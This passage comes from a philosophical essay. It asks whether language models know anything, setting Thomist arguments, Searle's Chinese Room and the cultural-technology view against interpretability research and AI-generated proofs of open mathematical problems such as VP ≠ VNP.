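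On this account, a book needs an author who understood it and a reader who can understand it. A language model has many readers. For most of its answers, there were also authors who understood the subject, usually a great many, none of whom the reader could name.

### The case for the store

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make the most developed modern case that models are like books. They argue that a large model lets people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and library catalogues do. A model also reorganises that information, as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. They say that cultural technologies only pass on and rearrange what intelligent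 agents produce, whereas the agents themselves perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals.

This argument does not depend on an immaterial mind. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could one day find truths for itself, because human brains do. They deny only that large models are such systems, partly because the models "have no conception of truth and falsity" and merely generate likely text.

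In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea that a language model is a "coarse-graining", a simplified summary that keeps the main features of something complicated. They add that researchers with access to a model and its training text can sometimes trace an answer back to particular documents. But their examples of coarse-graining also include macaques, which exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough record of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Aquinas would say that macaques know things in the way animals do. A knower can therefore rely on a summary to act, so calling a model a summary does not show that it is only a store.

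Searle's Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, applies more widely, to any computer program. He imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more characters, and he looks them up by shape and passes out the characters the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote his answers, yet he understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is not by itself enough for understanding.

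Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a television camera. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols. His answer to the first reply is weaker than it looks, because a man who calculated with billions of memorised weights might know nothing about how the process he was carrying out worked, just as he knows nothing about his own neurons. But the critics have not shown that the system does understand, so the thought experiment leaves both sides with the intuitions they started with.

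The theologian Edmund Lazzari applies Thomist ideas to chatbots directly. He begins with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had a soul, and he constructs the best Thomist argument he can for Lemoine's side:

1. Anything that uses grammatical language to say that something has a general feature, as in "the book is blue", knows universals.
2. Anything that knows universals has an immaterial power of knowing.
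3. Chatbots use language in this way.
4. So chatbots have an immaterial power of knowing.

Lazzari accepts the second premise and rejects the first and third. He says Thomists treat language as a sign of intellect only in speakers who got their universals from things. A person who says that the book is blue has seen a book, noticed its colour and judged that the colour belongs to it. He finds the same requirement in the work of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as the link between words and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, a model learns from English text and from photographs, with nothing to connect the two. If someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping, it cannot match the word "dogs" to the right part of the picture.

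That was a fair description of chatbots that learned from text alone. Many current models also train on captioned pictures, and they can count the jumping dogs. Lazzari limits his conclusion to the chatbots of his time. A Thomist can also reply that a camera feed is not sensation, for the reason Aquinas gave about bodies that undergo alteration. But that reply shifts the objection from the source of the model's information to the kind of thing that receives it, which returns us to the question about natures.

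Lazzari also considers whether training could give a model its universals in the way that God, in Aquinas's view, gives them to angels, who know without using senses. He answers that a model calculates how parts of its training data go together and never grasps the whole. He may be right, but the fact that a model calculates doesn't show that it fails to grasp the whole, since a description of a brain would also mention only many small events.

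Ricardo Crespo, an Argentine philosopher and economist, puts a related objection in terms of a medieval dispute. Nominalists held that only individuals exist and that universals are just names or concepts. *The Ontology of AI* (Crespo, 2024) calls AI "nominalist" because it can carry out some intellectual activities but cannot reach the essences and causes of things. *Does AI Think?* (Crespo, 2024) gives the argument. Aristotle describes a path from perception through memory to experience, and then a jump in which the mind grasps a principle through *nous*, often translated as intuition. Crespo says that AI only combines signs, since it can do its job without what lies behind them.

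Crespo acknowledges that if thinking is only turning data into signs and processing them, then AI thinks. He prefers Aristotle's view because people have the experience of glimpsing what a thing is without first collecting a huge number of observations. Language models do need far more text than any child hears. But when Tom Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 one definition of an invented word in 2020 and asked for a sentence using it, the model usually used the word sensibly. Crespo could say that this was only skill with signs, but to support that, he would need to look at what happens inside the model between the definition and the sentence.

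### Concepts and plans inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and examined its internal activity. Much of that activity was the same across the three languages. One component stood for smallness and another for oppositeness, while separate components for each language shaped the final word. When the researchers replaced the component for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. So the model was not simply looking up a French phrase in French text.

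They also asked the model for the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's line ended in "rabbit". A component for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in a component for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had evidently settled on an ending and then written toward it, although it was trained to predict one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

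Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they may have described the cases that were easiest to interpret. But their interventions answer the worry that they merely read the concepts into the model, as Nanda and colleagues' interventions did for the addition network.

This counts against Crespo's claim that AI does not go beyond signs. A component that is active for "small", "petit" and the Chinese word is not tied to any particular sign. But it might still have no connection to anything outside language, since it could record only that these words appear in similar contexts. Responding in a general way also does not amount to having a universal concept. Aquinas says that a sheep flees a wolf because it perceives the wolf as an enemy, and that sheep hate wolves in general, though no sheep has the concept of a wolf. He attributes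 this response to the estimative power, which he says all the higher animals have. A Thomist could say that the model's component for smallness is more like the sheep's response than like a botanist's understanding of oaks.

Accepting the comparison would create a serious problem for the Thomist, because a sheep is a substance with a nature, and its perception of wolves is real knowledge. If a language model had the same power, it would not be an artifact. The Thomist therefore has to claim that the model only resembles the sheep, as a smoke alarm does when it responds to every kind of smoke. The alarm is a fair comparison for a single component, but a less convincing one for the couplet, where the component for "rabbit" shaped the whole line leading up to that word.

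### A theorem that nobody had proved

Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in entirely new situations. Proofs of open mathematical problems are a clean test of this, because they cannot be in the training text. In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with top row 1, 2 and bottom row 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For larger grids, each formula has one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the rest. A 20 by 20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion products, but a shortcut calculates the determinant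 in a few thousand steps. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked whether the permanent also has a shortcut that uses only addition, multiplication and earlier results.

Anthropic's paper shows that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the grid, as Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity. In August, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* had picked a much weaker result about the permanent as the most exciting of that month's AI results. That result showed only that the number of steps must grow slightly faster than the number of entries in the grid.

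*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic's model found a proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs appeared about four hours apart, and they share some ideas but differ at important points. The report quotes Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, who says that the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

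The same week, OpenAI's system proved that multiplying large grids of numbers takes at least roughly *n* to the power 2.25 steps, matching the method OpenAI had published a month earlier. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), William Gasarch writes that he had expected either an improvement on that method or a long silence suggesting that nobody could find one. It had never occurred to him that someone would prove 2.25 optimal.

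These results rule out the simplest form of the store view, in which a model retrieves or paraphrases what someone has written. Defenders of a better version, Farrell and colleagues, foresaw that models might find connections no single person had noticed, because they combine so many people's work. A proof could be such a connection. But every step of a proof has to be right, and a system that merely produced likely text would go wrong somewhere in a long argument.

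A model might find proofs by producing thousands of attempts for a proof checker to sort, but whatever guides the search toward a promising strategy has to be mostly in the model. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released proofs for 372 open problems in October, its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it received, so failed attempts were certainly common. NASA's antenna program also succeeded through many attempts, without understanding antennas, by trying thousands of designs and using a formula to pick out the good ones. However, that formula gave partial credit, so each generation of designs could build on the last. A proof checker shows that a step fails but not whether the strategy is promising, and there are far too many possible arguments for blind guessing to reach a good one.

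Succeeding at something new is not the same as knowing. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, yet it knows no arithmetic. But the calculator follows a method that its designers already understood, and no one had a method for proving VP ≠ VNP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that having an AI fill in the details of his own proofs was a distant dream, and says he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself. He still believes that the larger problem of P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. That would be a limit on the models, but most human mathematicians have never invented a technique either.

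The proofs pose a difficulty for Aquinas's account of books, in which a book can teach because its author understood what it contains. Mathematicians who read Anthropic's paper learn why the permanent has no shortcut, which no human had understood before the model wrote the paper. The argument also resembles discovery as *Question Eleven* describes it, since it leads from known principles to new conclusions. A Thomist cannot dismiss the result by saying that the theorem was already implicit in the axioms, because that is true of everything human mathematicians discover.

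### Replies that do without an immaterial intellect

Aquinas allows that things without knowledge can cause it in people. A forester can learn a felled tree's age from its rings, even though nobody knew it before. *Question Eleven* also distinguishes an agent that has the whole of its effect in itself, as a teacher has the knowledge, from one that has only a part of it, as a warm medicine has warmth but not health. A Thomist can class the model with the medicine or the tree. It would then contain something that produces understanding in a mathematician without being understanding.

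This reply seems the best one for the proofs, and it does not need the premise that the intellect is immaterial. But a forester has to do the reasoning about tree rings, whereas the AI's paper sets out its reasoning in order, with definitions and lemmas. Wales's account of training could help here, since a network attuned to an order in its data may reproduce more of that order than any of the writers of that data noticed. The reply would be easier to accept if someone could say what else a system would have to do to count as reasoning.

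Other Thomist replies also work without the premise, including Lazzari's demand for contact with things outside language and appeals to Searle's Chinese Room. Searle, who was not a Thomist, thought understanding was a biological process. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, but his argument gives Thomists no reason to think that understanding needs an immaterial power.

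Thomists also hold that a thing's operations follow from what it is. They argue that thinking must be the act of a single thing, so if a network is an arrangement of charge in many chips, nothing there can think, and what looks like reasoning is many switches working in an order that people arranged or selected. This argument does not depend on immateriality either. But it applies the result of the test for substantial form to knowing, so it adds no new evidence about whether networks are artifacts. It also commits Thomists to saying that no performance, however good, could count against that result.

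### Replies that need one

The philosopher Gyula Klima argues that a computer processes everything in a material medium, so its information can be universal only in a secondary way, by depending on the human concepts behind it. If he is right, Lindsey and colleagues' component for smallness is in itself a particular state of a particular machine, and it is general only because people recognise what it responds to.

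A philosopher's essay in Public Discourse (2024) bases its whole case on Aquinas's idea of a mind as something free from material limits. The intellect is free because it can grasp any intelligible nature, not only what strikes the senses, and the will is free because people set their own goals. The philosopher says a language model has neither freedom and merely synthesises human representations, "as an echo in a cave is not the speech of rocks". The image suits a model that repeats what people have said, but it does not fit the new proofs, because an echo contains nothing the speaker couldn't say.

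The part about the will is stronger. It agrees with the earlier result that a network's learned goals do not seem to be for its own good, and it does not rely on an immaterial intellect, since an ox has its own purposes without one. The point about angels is also useful. Aquinas held that angels who appear to people do not strictly speak, but produce sounds like speech to convey what they understand. So on his view even a being with a mind can produce fluent language without really speaking, and fluency alone is little evidence either way.

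Klima has to explain why his argument doesn't also rule out human understanding, since the brain is as material as a chip. Thomists agree that the brain is material, but say that people understand by a power that uses the brain's images and is not an act of the brain. Aquinas infers this power from the fact that people understand universals. A defender of the network can make the same inference. If a model proves theorems about every grid of every size, it seems to deal with universals too, and Klima can't exclude it merely because it runs on chips, or he would have to exclude mathematicians because they think with neurons. This parallel was the strength of the argument that Lazzari built for Lemoine.

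The Thomist can answer that people know from within that they understand, rather than by examining their own output. They attribute understanding to other people because others are the same kind of creature. Crespo's appeal to the experience of thinking is an argument of this kind. It breaks the parallel between people and models, since nobody has such evidence that a model understands. But it justifies only doubt about whether models understand, so a Thomist who wants to deny that they do needs a further argument.

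Aquinas offers an argument that training cannot produce a knower, though only for those who accept his premise that the intellect is immaterial. If it is, no arrangement of matter can produce it. Even human parents do not produce their child's intellect, because God creates each human soul directly. Training rearranges charge, so it cannot produce a knower, whatever the network goes on to prove. Lemoine, who called himself a Christian mystic priest, asked who he was to tell God where souls can be put. Aquinas would reply, from Question 76 of the Summa Theologiae, that a soul which has to learn through the senses needs a body that can feel, above all one with a sense of touch. God could make such a body from any material, but the result would be a new animal rather than a trained network.
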